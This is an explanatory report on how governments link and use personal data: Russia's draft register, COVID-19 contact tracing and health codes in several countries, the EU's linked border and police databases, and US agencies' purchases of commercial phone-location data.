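The hackers also caused a delay. On 5 December 2025 they destroyed more than 80 of Mikord's servers, and the summons website went down for five days. Grigory Sverdlin, the head of Get Lost, said in Meduza's *Anti-war activist Grigory Sverdlin says hackers have paralyzed Russia’s military draft database* (2025) that the automatic bans had stopped working, although officials could still impose them by hand. TVP World's *Hackers say they crippled Russia’s digital military draft* reports that the Defence Ministry insisted the register was operating normally.

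The Russian state acted against individuals before the register was ready. It mobilised 300,000 men in 2022 using the old files. In November 2024, just after the register's national launch was delayed again, police in Moscow were detaining men of draft age at home, in the street and on the metro, and taking them away in handcuffs.

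## Contact tracing and health codes in the COVID-19 pandemic

Russia took almost two and a half years to start enforcing a conscription law at the border, but in early 2020 the coronavirus gave governments around the world a reason to join records within weeks. Contact tracers try to find everyone who has recently been close to an infected person, but patients often can't remember, or never knew, who sat near them on a bus. Phones, bank cards and street cameras had already recorded much of this information. Some countries formally suspended obligations under human-rights treaties, but the results depended more on what data each government already held, what its laws allowed and how engineers designed the new systems.

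### Israel's phone-tracking tool

Israel could start tracing contacts almost at once because its security service, Shin Bet, already had the data. For nearly two decades, phone companies had been sending it records of who contacted whom and where each phone was. The public learned of this database, known as "the Tool", from a newspaper only after Shin Bet had begun using it on coronavirus patients, according to Cahane (2021) in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*.

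The health ministry sent Shin Bet the identity of each patient. Shin Bet traced where the patient's phone had been over the previous two weeks and looked for people who had been within two metres of it for at least 15 minutes. It sent the ministry their names, identity numbers, phone numbers and birth dates, with the time and place of contact. The ministry then texted them orders to quarantine.

Shin Bet first used the Tool this way around 8 March 2020, without any legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations on 17 March. The Library of Congress' *Israel Security Agency’s Involvement in COVID-19 Tracing Scrutinized* (2020) describes the Supreme Court's first ruling, on 26 April. The judges accepted that the outbreak had been a grave and immediate danger, but held that continuing much beyond the end of April would require a law from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They also gave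 infected journalists the right to ask a judge to keep their details from Shin Bet.

The tracking stopped in June because cases had fallen. When they rose again, the Knesset passed a stopgap law on 1 July and a fuller one on 20 July. The second law let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, if it had no suitable alternative. A Knesset committee had to approve at least every second authorisation. The government then authorised tracking 12 times without a gap. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but the Knesset had dissolved after failing to pass a budget, and the dissolution automatically extended the law until July.

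### False alarms and the court's second ruling

Phone location is often too imprecise to show whether two people were in the same room. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) gives an example in which Shin Bet's Tool listed people on different floors of a building as close contacts. The State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, found that Shin Bet had listed 499,577 contacts by 3 August 2020, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5 percent, turned out to be infected. The rate was about 24 percent among contacts whom human tracers found by interviewing patients. After adjusting for relatives and duplicates, the health ministry calculated a rate of 7.3 percent for the Tool.

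The case for the Tool was that it was quick and reached people whom the interviewers missed. It located almost 30 percent of confirmed patients. Interviewers were few and slow that summer. Of 76 sampled interviews from Jerusalem, about 64 percent began four or more days after the positive test, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*.

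The tracking sent a very large number of people into quarantine unnecessarily. The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system* reports that 70,949 people received messages in the first week after tracking resumed in July 2020. About a third appealed, and the ministry released 54 percent of those who did. Haleva-Amir, in *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19*, counts about 645,000 messages between July and September. Some people left their smartphones at home or bought basic phones to avoid the Tool, although it could track basic phones too.

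By February 2021 more than half of the people who received a message were objecting, and about two-thirds of those objections succeeded, so the ministry was withdrawing at least a third of its quarantine orders. Some of the successful callers may have been real contacts who wanted to leave the house, but other people must have stayed in quarantine wrongly because they didn't know how to object.

The Supreme Court of Israel ruled again on 1 March 2021, in *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021). It left the law in place but criticized how the government had used it. The government had never narrowed the tracking, even though the number of interviewers had grown from about 1,000 to 3,000 since the previous summer and millions of people had been vaccinated. The privacy authority had recommended narrowing it since October, and Shin Bet also wanted a smaller role. Justice Hanan Melzer wrote that the Tool's errors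 had put tens of thousands of people into needless quarantine.

Israel's High Court ruled that from 14 March Shin Bet could trace only patients who refused to cooperate or who named no contacts. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) counts about 4,500 patients who refused to cooperate among 720,000 confirmed cases between September 2020 and April 2021, or 0.6 percent. Ravia and Hammer (2021) report in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking of COVID-19* that the Knesset then ended the tracking altogether.

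The government brought the Tool back that November for the omicron variant, again by emergency regulation. This time the court allowed it, since the regulations lasted only five days and covered few people. But on 2 December the government announced that it would not renew them (Ben Zion, 2021, *Israel halts controversial tech to track omicron variant*). Cahane thinks the real reason was that Knesset members from several parties opposed the law the government would have needed next.

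Because the Tool was available, the government had less reason to improve the alternatives. The government's voluntary tracing app had fewer than a million downloads. In one week of summer 2020, 71,600 people installed it and 74,000 removed it.

### South Korea's law from an earlier epidemic

When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea already had a law that let health officials demand patients' location and payment records in an epidemic. It passed the law in July 2015, less than two months after its first case of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus. South Korea handled the MERS outbreak badly, and the law was one of 48 reforms that followed, according to Exemplars in Global Health, a research programme.

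South Korean phone companies must log which mast each phone connects to so that police can use the logs in criminal investigations. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, explains that the health ministry gained access to these existing logs during the pandemic, and that officials similarly repurposed security-camera footage. In Singapore, data later passed in the other direction, from health officials to police.

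At first, South Korean investigators had to request data from each company or agency separately. In late March 2020, about two months after the country's first case, the government introduced the Epidemic Investigation Support System, which combined phone locations and card payments on a platform built for managing cities. The government reported that tracing one patient's movements then took about ten minutes instead of about a day. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that after a man tested positive in Seoul that May, officials confirmed within minutes that he had visited five bars and clubs on a recent night out.

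Most of the time saved probably came from faster requests and replies, since phone and card numbers need little matching. South Korea also already had a finished platform and a law in place, but connecting them still took two months.

South Korea limited what officials published more than what they collected. Early in the outbreak, health authorities posted patients' routes in enough detail for neighbours to recognise the patients. The national human-rights commission objected in March 2020, and the authorities began to publish less. In 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the power to collect location data.

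### Red codes for bank customers in China

The Chinese city of Hangzhou launched a health code on 11 February 2020, 19 days after the lockdown of Wuhan. It appeared in the payment app Alipay and gave each person a colour. Green meant free movement, while yellow or red meant quarantine. Other cities and provinces introduced their own codes within weeks. People soon had to show one to enter a station, a shop or their own housing estate, so an official could confine a person remotely by changing their code.

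In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned bank depositors' health codes red. Several small rural banks had frozen withdrawals, and depositors from around China were travelling to Henan to protest. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, one woman in Qingdao got a red code when she scanned a Zhengzhou code on 11 June, while still planning her trip. A week later her Qingdao code also turned red, although she had not left home.

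Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) identifies Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's political and legal affairs commission, as the man who made the decision. Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*, puts the number of people affected at more than 1,000, while The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) refers to thousands of codes.

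Feng needed only a list of depositors and someone who could change their health codes, not a new law or new software. The authorities never explained how officials got customer details from four banks. This is the most worrying part of the case, because it means someone joined bank records to the health system informally and without a public record of how it was done.

Depositors complained online and to journalists, and their codes turned green again after heavy press coverage. On 22 June the city's anti-corruption authority announced punishments for four officials and a data company executive. Publicity and Communist Party discipline stopped the abuse without a court's involvement. But about two weeks later more depositors found their codes were red, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many turned green as soon as the depositors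 rang the city's hotline.

### Singapore's promise

Singapore released its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored them. If a user tested positive, the health ministry collected the codes from that person's phone. The ministry's own server had issued the codes, so the ministry could identify whose phones they came from.

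In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that officials would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could have it. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether data. The police had already used it in a murder case. The news site Mothership (2021) reports that Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he "had not thought of the CPC".

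His promise had no legal force. A general police power covered the data from the day the app began to collect it, and nobody had written an exception. Three days later, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised a law. Parliament passed it on 2 February, 29 days after Tan's answer. The law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

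That was quick, but the law also confirmed a use the minister had ruled out. Leaving the programme in protest was impractical for most people, since they increasingly needed it to enter public places. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that it had 4.9 million users by the end of April, in a country of about 5.5 million.

### The Apple–Google design

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a tracing system for their phones that gave governments much less data. It also used Bluetooth, but the phones did the matching:

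1. Each phone generates random codes, changes them every few minutes and broadcasts them.
2. Phones nearby store the codes they receive. At this point nobody else has a copy.
3. A user who tests positive gets a passkey from the health authority and can choose to send the phone's own codes to a central server.
4. Other phones download those codes and compare them with the ones they have stored. If enough match, the phone warns its owner.

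The server therefore holds random codes from infected people who agreed to share them, but no names, locations or list of who met whom. Police who obtained all this data would learn almost nothing unless they also had the right phones. In Singapore, contact records also stayed on the phone at first, but the health ministry could identify the people behind the codes.

This design is a technical firewall. A legal firewall depends on officials obeying it and parliament keeping it, but no new law or emergency decree could produce records that nobody had collected. A government could still have demanded a different app, but it would have had to persuade people to install it and then wait for new data to build up. The design also protected only the app's data, and Shin Bet needed only the location records that phone companies still held.

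Public health officials lost a good deal of useful information because the companies barred apps that used the system from collecting location data. BuzzFeed News' *What Are Exposure Notifications, And How Are They Different From Contact Tracing* reports experts' view that knowing where infectious people were would have helped officials decide which places to lock down or reopen and where to send protective equipment. Vern Dosch, who led contact tracing in North Dakota, told Michigan Public (2020) that he had been excited by the companies' announcement. His state had built its own app to help tracers learn where patients had been, but the new system could not provide that information. Tracers also couldn't call people who had received warnings, because the warnings were anonymous.

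Stateline's *For States' COVID Contact Tracing Apps, Privacy Tops Utility* (2021) explains that Apple and Google were responding to public concern, when polls showed Americans divided over whether the government should track infected people by phone. Even so, it is uncomfortable that two companies, rather than a legislature, decided what health departments could know.

Israel's experience suggests that location data might not have helped as much as officials hoped, because tracers with full access to it sent hundreds of thousands of people home, few of whom were infected. South Korea's success better supports the officials' view, but the country also had plenty of tests and trained investigators, so its success doesn't show how much the joined records contributed.

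### Norway withdraws its app

Norway first tried a central database. Its app, Smittestopp, launched on 16 April 2020 and sent users' Bluetooth contacts and satellite locations to the national health institute, NIPH. By 3 June, people had downloaded it 1.6 million times and almost 600,000 were sharing data, according to Computer Weekly. The app had not yet warned anyone of contact with an infected person, partly because Norway had few cases.

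On 12 June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice of a temporary ban. Its main ground, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), was that the intrusion was no longer proportionate. NIPH disagreed but stopped collecting data within four days. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, said Norway would lose time in developing and testing the app and have less control over the spread of the virus.

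The authority imposed the ban in July, and NIPH abandoned the app. According to the law-review article *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, a replacement built on the Apple–Google system arrived on 21 December. Norway went without a tracing app for about six months, including the autumn wave. The immediate loss was small because the first app had warned nobody, but Stoltenberg was right about the lost time.

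### Five systems compared

For Singapore, the table covers police use of the data, and for China it covers only the Zhengzhou case.

| Date | Israel | South Korea | Singapore | Zhengzhou | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | February 2020: first cases | 20 January 2020: first case | May 2020: a murder | June 2022: depositors travel to protest | February 2020: first case |
| Legal authority | 17 March 2020: emergency regulations | July 2015: law after MERS | Existing criminal procedure code | None | March 2020: regulation |
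| Access | Shin Bet already had the data | Late March 2020: joint platform | Not public | Not explained | 16 April 2020: app launches |
| Linkage | About 8 March 2020 | Late March 2020 on the platform | Not public | By 11 June 2022 | None known |
| First use | March 2020: quarantine orders | Early 2020: tracing by separate requests | Not public | By 11 June 2022: red codes | None by 3 June 2020 |
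| First effective check | 14 March 2021 (26 April 2020 for journalists) | None that stopped collection | 2 February 2021: law limits police use | June 2022: codes restored, but more turn red in July | 16 June 2020: collection stops |

Israel's tracking ran for about a year before the court's main limit took effect, with a break of a few weeks when cases fell. Norway's regulator took only two months to act, partly because it could order a ban itself and cases were low, so stopping the app seemed less dangerous than stopping the Tool would have seemed during an Israeli winter wave.

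### What was deleted

Singapore has given the fullest account of dismantling its system. By February 2024 it had shut down TraceTogether and SafeEntry, its check-in system for public places, and deleted their data, including the registration details it had kept in case a new variant appeared. The New Paper's *TraceTogether, SafeEntry discontinued* reports that the government also took apart the computer systems behind them. The police will keep the data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. According to ZDNET's *Singapore removes personal data collected for COVID-19 contact tracing*, the Smart Nation Group, a government agency, confirmed the deletion, so the public has only the government's own statement as evidence.

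Norway's health institute also announced the deletion of its database, though under the supervision of a regulator that had just forced it to stop. China dropped most health-code checks in December 2022. In March 2023, police in the eastern city of Wuxi said they had destroyed a billion pieces of pandemic data, with outside auditors and notaries taking part. Witnesses can confirm that officials wiped a particular data store, but they can't rule out earlier copies.

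Shin Bet kept its tracing data on separate servers and deleted it after 7 days at first, and later after 14. The State Comptroller of Israel examined these arrangements and found four incidents in which the service had broken its rules in ways that could affect privacy. The deletions applied only to contact-tracing data. Shin Bet had the Tool before the pandemic and kept it, so the government could use it to track patients again within days when omicron appeared.

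## The European Union's linked border and police databases

The European Union published its plan to link six databases and debated the draft laws for 17 months before adopting them in May 2019, whereas Israelis learned of Shin Bet's phone database from a newspaper. The EU databases mainly cover people from outside the EU. An EU agency, eu-LISA, runs or is building the central part of each database, and national border guards, police and asylum offices use them.

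| System | What it holds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Alerts on wanted or missing people, people refused entry or ordered to leave, and stolen objects | In use |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applications, with fingerprints and photographs | In use; new version due in 2028–2029 |
| Eurodac | Fingerprints and faces of asylum seekers and irregular migrants | New version launched in June 2026 |
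| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Border crossings by non-EU visitors on short stays, with faces and fingerprints | In use, with some gaps |
| ETIAS | Travel permits for visitors who don't need a visa | Not launched |
| ECRIS-TCN | An index showing which countries hold criminal convictions of non-EU nationals | Still in preparation in June 2026 |

### One search and one identity file

The 2019 law consists of two regulations, one for borders and visas and one for police and asylum, which create four shared components. One of these, the European search portal, is a federated search. An official enters a name, a passport number or a fingerprint, and the portal queries the six systems, the data of the EU's police agency Europol, and two Interpol databases. Under the EU's police and asylum regulation (2019), each category of user has a profile that determines which systems reply and with what data.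 The reply does not indicate whether there are records that the user has no right to see.

The shared biometric matching service compares fingerprints and faces across the systems. It stores templates, numerical descriptions that nobody should be able to turn back into the original images. A fingerprint works much like a shared identity number in ordinary record linkage, so records can match even if the name and birth date differ.

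The common identity repository is a central database with a file on each person registered in any of the systems except SIS. Each file contains the person's name, passport details and biometrics. Other details, such as the dates of border crossings, stay in the original systems. The EU's border and visa regulation (2019) requires a tag on every record to show which system it came from, and the repository uses the tags to control access.

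The multiple-identity detector looks for people who appear under more than one identity. It marks a suspicious pair of records with a yellow link, which an official must then examine. The official turns the link white if both records legitimately belong to one person, green if they belong to two people, or red if someone appears to be using a false identity.

A red link is a new and damaging fact about a person that none of the separate systems contained. NAIH, Hungary's data protection authority, repeats the EU's assurance that linking the systems does not mean collecting more data, which is true of names and fingerprints but not of red links.

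### One traveller's record

Suppose a Colombian man, who doesn't need a visa, flies to Madrid for a holiday after all four components are working. A border guard scans his passport, photographs him and takes four fingerprints. The Entry/Exit System records when and where he arrived, the repository stores his identity, and the matching service stores his templates. The guard's search also shows whether any country has issued an alert for him.

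Two months later he applies for asylum in Germany under a different surname. The matching service finds the same fingerprints in the Madrid record, and the detector creates a yellow link. A German official compares the files. Colombians usually have two surnames, so he may have given the other one. If so, she should turn the link white. If she decides he meant to deceive, she turns it red and must normally inform him in writing.

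Later a police officer stops him in the street, and he isn't carrying his papers. If that country has passed a law allowing it, the officer can scan his fingerprints and search the repository. The reply gives his name and passport details but not the system they came from, so it doesn't reveal that he asked for asylum.

A detective investigating terrorism or another serious crime gets a different reply, a match-flag, which names the systems that hold data on the man but shows none of the data. The detective must then request access under each system's own rules, and the log must refer to the case file. The regulation describes the flag as a "very limited interference" with data protection. Even so, a detective who sees a flag for Eurodac learns that the man has probably sought asylum or been caught without permission to enter or stay.

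### From the Paris attacks to the first search

More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015, and officials often could not establish who they were. On 13 November terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. Two of the bombers had come through Greece posing as Syrian refugees. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, began work on linking the databases in April 2016, two weeks after further bombings in Brussels.

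Supporters of the plan could also point to Anis Amri, who killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market that December. German police said he had used 14 identities. A multiple-identity detector might have connected some of them sooner, but the police had already classed him as dangerous and watched him for months. As with the hijackers of 11 September, the main failure was probably not a lack of data.

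The Commission proposed the two regulations on 12 December 2017, and they came into force on 11 June 2019, according to eucrim's *Works on Interoperability of EU Information Systems Can Start*. Governments then repeatedly missed their targets. The October 2023 timetable, described in Statewatch's *Database delays*, scheduled the Entry/Exit System for the second half of 2024 and ETIAS for the first half of 2025. In October 2024 the Commission called off a launch planned for November because France, Germany and the Netherlands were not ready. In March 2025 ministers set new dates of October 2025 for the Entry/Exit System and late 2026 for ETIAS, according to EU Reporter's *Revised timeline for the EES and ETIAS* (2025).

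The matching service was ready in May 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025), which represents the national governments. The Entry/Exit System started on 12 October 2025 and officially became fully operational on 10 April 2026. The search portal, the identity repository and the new Eurodac launched on 12 June 2026, seven years and a day after the regulations came into force, according to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters into operation*. Eurodac malfunctioned that day during an update, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026). The launch did not include the multiple-identity detector. Biometric Update's *EU target for interoperable police, border biometrics databases delayed until 2027* had given a target for the detector of the last quarter of 2026.

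ETIAS has no launch date and is unlikely to start before 2027. According to Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, the official reason is that the Entry/Exit System, which has had software faults and long queues, must first be completely stable. In October, Yıldırım (2026) reported in *AB'den havalimanlarındaki EES aksaklıklarına ilişkin üye ülkelere eleştiri* that Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, blamed national governments for the problems. eu-LISA's management board (eu-LISA, 2026) pointed to the effort of delivering and running several large systems at once.

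Officials have also disputed what counts as a delay. When the Commission let countries scale back biometric checks during the summer of 2026, its spokesman Markus Lammert said the law had always allowed such flexibility, according to Travelling for Business. The immigration consultancy Newland Chase (2026) notes that the rules permitting it expired on 6 September. A week later, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that officials had informally allowed nine countries to put off full checks indefinitely.

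The Entry/Exit System had registered more than 52 million entries and exits by mid-April 2026, according to eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026). Border guards had refused entry to over 27,000 people, and the Commission described just over 700 of them as security risks. The Commission did not say how many of these people the guards would have stopped with the older databases alone.

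### How Eurodac's purpose widened

The Brussels think tank EPC (2025) explains that Eurodac began on 15 January 2003 as a tool for deciding which country had to examine an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany after giving fingerprints in Greece, Germany could ask Greece to take the case. Police had no access to the database at that time.

A 2013 law let national police and Europol search Eurodac in cases of terrorism and serious crime, starting in July 2015. The European Data Protection Supervisor had objected in 2012 that the existence of the data did not justify a new use for it, and that the Commission had not shown why police should single out asylum seekers. Eurodac keeps asylum seekers' fingerprints for ten years, so police could search prints that people had given nearly a decade earlier only to claim asylum.

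The version launched in June 2026 is meant for managing migration much more generally. It adds facial images, names and passport details, and covers children from the age of six instead of 14. It keeps records of people caught crossing the border irregularly for five years, up from 18 months, and also stores data on people found staying illegally. Purpose limitation did not prevent these changes, because legislators changed the purpose itself through the normal legislative process.

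### Objections and safeguards

The Supervisor and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published opinions on the proposals in April 2018. The Supervisor called linking the databases a political choice rather than a technical one and warned that it would mark a "point of no return". He thought the grounds for police identity checks were too vague, and that routine police access to data collected for other purposes would seriously breach purpose limitation.

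The Fundamental Rights Agency saw some benefits in linking the databases, such as finding missing children. But it feared that errors would do more damage once they could spread between systems, and that people would struggle to find and correct them. For example, a link between a woman's records might be flagged as suspicious because she had changed her name when she married. The agency also warned that police might choose whom to check based on ethnic appearance.

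The Commission's draft would have let police search the repository simply to identify someone, if national law allowed it. The final law also requires a reason, such as missing papers, doubts about the person's identity or a refusal to cooperate. The person must be present when the check begins, and police may not check children under 12 unless it is in the child's interests. These conditions closely follow the Supervisor's advice, so his objections changed the law, although they did not stop the project.

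Oversight after a search is weaker. eu-LISA logs which country or agency made each query through the portal, when, and which systems it searched. National authorities log their own staff's queries. Both must erase the logs after a year unless an inspection already needs them. But by law, national regulators and the Supervisor need to carry out full audits only once every four years, and a regulator that audited no more often would find about three-quarters of the logs already erased.

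### The Court of Justice and passenger data

The EU's clearest judicial limit on this kind of surveillance concerns a separate set of data, the passenger name records held by airlines, which include itineraries, contact details, payment information and baggage. The Commission proposed in 2011 that airlines send these records to national police units, but a committee of the European Parliament rejected the idea in 2013. Parliament approved it on 14 April 2016, 153 days after the Paris attacks. The resulting directive let governments keep every passenger's data for five years.

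A Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 21 June 2022. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it much more narrowly. Governments may keep data for longer than six months only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk connected with terrorism or serious crime. They may collect data on all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise must select particular routes or airports. The Court also barred them from using AI that changes its own criteria for flagging passengers.

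The judges noted that human review found at least five out of six people flagged automatically in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. One would expect mostly wrong matches when searching for a rare trait among millions of travellers.

The ruling came four years after the deadline for national laws. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was still urging governments to amend their laws to comply with it.

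| Date | Linked databases | Passenger records |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 13 November 2015: Paris attacks | 13 November 2015: Paris attacks |
| Legal authority | 11 June 2019: regulations in force | 27 April 2016: directive |
| Access | 12 June 2026: portal and repository launch | Varied; national laws due by May 2018 |
| Linkage | Not public | Varied by country |
| First use | Not public | Varied by country |
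| First effective check | None known | 21 June 2022: Court narrows the directive |

### What a later government would inherit

The EU built the system through open legislation, which produced better rules than a secret programme would have. The occupiers of the Netherlands could rewrite Dutch law by decree, but no single government can do that to EU law. The portal also answers queries about particular people rather than supplying copies of whole databases, so a hostile government in one country would find it hard to take all the data.

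A government could still search for particular people. Its own officials would state the reason for each search, and a national regulator, which the government might have weakened, would check the logs. The government could also pass the national law needed for street checks. European data protection law lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency.

The long delay offers little lasting protection, because it came mostly from problems with software and border equipment and from governments that weren't ready. Now that the portal works, giving another group of officials access would take a change in the law and a new user profile, without another seven years of building. The passenger-data vote shows that European legislators can move within months after an attack. Politicians also risk little by widening access, because most people in the databases are foreigners who can't vote in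 EU countries. The 2019 safeguards seem to protect fairly well against casual misuse by an official but only weakly against a determined majority of legislators.

Further links are planned. *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), a critical account of the project, reports that national police forces are due to begin searching facial images in one another's databases in mid-2027. It also reports that the United States wants automated access to fingerprints and faces in national police databases, and has threatened to end visa-free travel for countries that don't agree by 31 December 2026. On 1 December, the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026) announced a provisional deal with Parliament on an EU travel app.

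## Commercial data: phone location, data brokers and licence-plate networks

The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, paid about $90,000 for tools that included a search system covering phones around the world. It needed only a contract because advertising companies had already collected and joined the data for their own purposes. American police have also connected thousands of local licence-plate cameras, mostly by changing a setting. By comparison, the European Union needed two regulations and seven years before officials could search its databases together.

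### From a weather app to a police search

Suppose a woman in Tucson opens a weather app that has permission to use her location. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a University of Toronto study, describes two ways her location can leave the phone.

- **Software inside the app.** App makers often build in a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made piece of code from another company. It may show adverts or count users, and it can also send the phone's location to the company that supplied it.
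- **The advertising auction.** When the app has space for an advert, an automated auction decides in under a second which one she sees. The auction software sends details of her phone, often with its location, to dozens or hundreds of firms so that they can bid. Firms that lose the auction can still keep the data.

A broker then pools the points from many apps. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* traces one chain of companies. Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the data to government agencies, and another company, Babel Street, made Venntel's data searchable through a tool called Locate X. An analyst draws a shape on a map, sees every phone that entered it during the chosen hours, and can follow each one backwards and forwards in time.

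Webloc, the tool Pinal County bought, works in much the same way. The Israeli firm Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the American company Penlink now sells it. Documents from 2021 describe records from up to 500 million devices, updated every four to 24 hours. A 2023 contract document lists three years of history as available. Police could therefore see the woman's visit to a shop the next day, and an officer who became interested in her later could look up where she had been in previous years.

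Penlink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers obtain users' consent and remove sensitive places, and that Webloc holds only locations and device identifiers. The researchers could not verify these claims. They also found that brokers keep losing data sources, partly because Apple now makes apps ask before tracking people.

Webloc is a central database, but a private company copies the data. A broker makes money by agreeing to requests that a clinic or a tax office might refuse.

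### A phone's number and its owner's name

Each location point usually carries a mobile advertising identifier, a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. In a legal memo, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently relied on the fact that this identifier is not a name or phone number. Venkatesh and Yu (2026) published the heavily redacted memo in *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued to obtain it.

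The best-known evidence against ICE's view is a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which used 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave locations only to the nearest mast and times only to the hour, yet four points from a person's trace were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because the share of unique traces fell only with roughly the tenth root of the precision. Data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths as many people unique.

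Later research on satellite-positioning data found similar results with as few as three points in some datasets, according to Resch. Larger datasets also give people little protection. In 2021 Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million.

A unique trace doesn't contain a name, so the analyst has to link it to a person. The easiest clue is where the phone is at night. Governments already hold home addresses in tax and driving-licence files, and employers' names in wage records. Few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else. Companies also sell lists that match advertising identifiers to names and email addresses.

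In an internal report described by Citizen Lab, Tucson police gave the example of a series of burglaries in which thieves took thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. Officers searched for phones that had been near the scenes. The phones led them to a bar where the suspect worked, to his former girlfriend, and to an apartment where the phones returned after each crime. The department had bought the tools with border-security money to investigate sex trafficking, but it also used them to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited.

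Commercial phone location data can also point police to the wrong person. Advertising companies admit that much of their location data is inaccurate. Errors do little harm when police are following a known phone, because they can ignore the occasional impossible location. But when police search for phones that were at a particular place, an error can wrongly place someone there.

### Contracts and searches

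The table uses contract records examined by Citizen Lab and by Venkatesh and Yu. Agencies usually buy Webloc together with Tangles, Penlink's tool for searching social media and other websites.

| Buyer | Product | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Tangles and Webloc | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Venntel data | 2019 and 2020 | Over $2 million |
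| Customs and Border Protection | Babel Street renewal | 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street | 12 months from 2019 | Over $600,000 |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | Tangles and Webloc | One year from 2021 | $198,000 |
| Dallas police | Tangles, probably with Webloc | Three years from 2025 | $303,963 |
| El Salvador's national police | Tangles, Webloc and a tool for fake accounts | From December 2020 | $680,000 |

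Agencies vary in how much they search. Los Angeles police made 136 queries in their Cobwebs system in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in September 2023 that Customs and Border Protection had made more than 55,000 queries in two location databases over fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and that ICE had made more than 16,000 with its 2020 supplier. The inspector general also found that both agencies had bought the data without the privacy reviews the department required, and that one customs employee had used it to track coworkers.

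Some officials inside the department had objected much earlier. According to the ACLU's *New Records Detail DHS Purchase and Use*, the department temporarily halted all projects that used Venntel data because of unanswered legal and privacy questions, but then continued buying. ICE said it had stopped using such data in late 2023. According to SC Media's *ICE seeks ad tech data for investigations, raises privacy concerns*, ICE bought Webloc in September 2025 and asked advertising-technology companies in January 2026 what personal, financial, location and health data they could supply.

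It is not fully clear whether the FBI buys Americans' location data. At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Ron Wyden, a Democrat, asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying it. Patel replied that the bureau does buy "commercially available information" and that this information had produced valuable intelligence. The Washington Times (2026) reported his answer as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, and as a reversal of what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* points out that Patel may have meant commercial data in general. But he was answering a question about location data, and he did not deny buying it.

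The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), James Adams, also avoided giving a yes or no answer. His agency had told Congress in January 2021 that it paid another agency to buy phone locations from around the world. It moved the American location data into a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, oversight office and leaders. They had received permission five times in two and a half years. This low number suggests that an agency can use bought data sparingly if it wants to, but its leaders could relax the rules without outside approval. The National Security Agency has had a policy of not buying Americans' location data, but its nominated director would not commit to keeping that policy, as Wyden told the Senate in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (2026).

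Purchases outside the United States are harder to trace. Citizen Lab and the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi found that Hungary's domestic intelligence service had used Webloc since at least 2022, and that the government bought six more licences in March 2026. The researchers think apps probably cannot lawfully pass on data for this purpose under EU data protection law. They sent 96 information requests to European authorities, most of which refused, did not reply or would neither confirm nor deny using the tool.

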